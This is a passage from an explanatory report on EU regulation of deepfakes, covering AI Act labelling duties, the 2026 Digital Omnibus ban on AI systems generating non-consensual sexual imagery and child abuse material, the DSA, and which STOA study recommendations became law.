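These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, had entered into force six days earlier. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted it as part of a wider reform of EU digital law. It gave providers with systems already on the market an extra four months, until 2 December 2026, to add marks, but gave deployers no extra time. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for violations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

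The STOA team had also asked for clearer rules on what a label should look like. The Commission published guidelines on 20 July 2026, and there is a voluntary code of practice. Under the omnibus, the Commission may set common rules if it finds such a code inadequate.

The Commission's guidelines have made over-broad labelling a more pressing problem. According to a summary by the European Outdoor Group, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, they extend the term "deepfake" to "plausibly existing subjects". So a clothing company that generates a realistic hiker for an advertisement may have to label a picture of someone who doesn't exist. If many harmless pictures carry labels, people may stop noticing them, or assume that every picture without a label is genuine.

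The broad reading is defensible because viewers usually can't tell whether the hiker exists and may be misled either way. The guidelines also include a test of whether the content would seem authentic in its context, which should exclude some harmless cases.

### The ban on AI systems that make sexual images

Labelling a deepfake does little to protect a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video. The STOA team had therefore proposed bans on particular uses, and the EU has now adopted one. After a political agreement in May 2026, the Parliament approved the omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the press release *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026). The omnibus's new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, so there is hardly any experience of enforcing them yet.

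The first prohibition concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The second concerns child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules in either of two cases:

- The system is intended to make such material, like an app that offers to undress people in photographs.
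- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without major technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

The second case matters for general image generators. A company can't escape the ban by pointing to its terms of use if a simple change of wording gets past its filters. The European Parliament and Council name possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse and filtering its output. They consider measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. This leaves companies somewhat unsure how good their filters must be, but a fixed technical standard would soon be out of date.

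Deployers break the rules only if they use a system in order to make such material, so accidental results don't count. The legislators acknowledge that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but consider it justified and narrow enough. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions, images made with consent, or edits that leave the degree of nudity unchanged, such as a new background.

The ban targets the systems and their use, and the exclusion of personal activity may again exempt some individuals, so criminal law is still needed. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

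### Which recommendations became law

The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. It contains the common reporting procedure and the right to contest removals that Karaboga described, and it still does not oblige platforms to search all uploads for illegal content. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Article 35 lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure they can take, so these platforms may have to label deepfakes, but there is no general duty for platforms to do so.

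| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make providers of deepfake tools build in labels (STOA study, Karaboga) | Adopted, as machine-readable marks |
| Limit the exceptions to labelling (STOA study) | Largely adopted |
| Ban certain uses (STOA study) | Adopted for sexual images, not for political deepfakes |
| Classify deepfake tools as high-risk (STOA study) | Not adopted |
| Make platforms detect and label deepfakes (STOA study, Karaboga) | Partly adopted, for very large platforms |
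| Restrict the spread of detection software (STOA study, Karaboga) | Not adopted |
| Add voice and facial data to the GDPR's specially protected data (STOA study) | Not adopted beyond the existing rule on biometric identification |
| Support victims (STOA study, Karaboga) | Partly adopted, in the 2024 directive |

The final AI Act no longer lists police use of deepfake detectors as high-risk. It still lists systems that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, and that category may cover some of the same software.

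It is much harder to show that the study caused any of this. The common reporting procedure was already in the Commission's proposal for the DSA. The marking duty for providers and the DSA's passage on deepfakes were added during the negotiations. Parliament took part in those negotiations and had commissioned the study, so some influence is plausible. But other critics were examining the same drafts, and no official text credits the study or Karaboga's chapter with either change.

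The European Parliament and Council give a different reason for the ban on sexual deepfakes. They cite developments since the AI Act's adoption, particularly the spread of "nudification" apps. None of the omnibus's 47 recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, mentions the STOA study. This is weak evidence that the study had no influence, because recitals rarely cite research, but the developments that Parliament and Council cite came years after the study.

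Karaboga ended the chapter by declaring that lawmakers were no longer slow to notice technological dangers. This was too optimistic. The first well-known deepfakes were pornographic videos with celebrities' faces, posted by an anonymous Reddit user in 2017. The EU agreed to require labels on deepfakes in 2024 but did not ban the tools for making pornographic ones until 2026.
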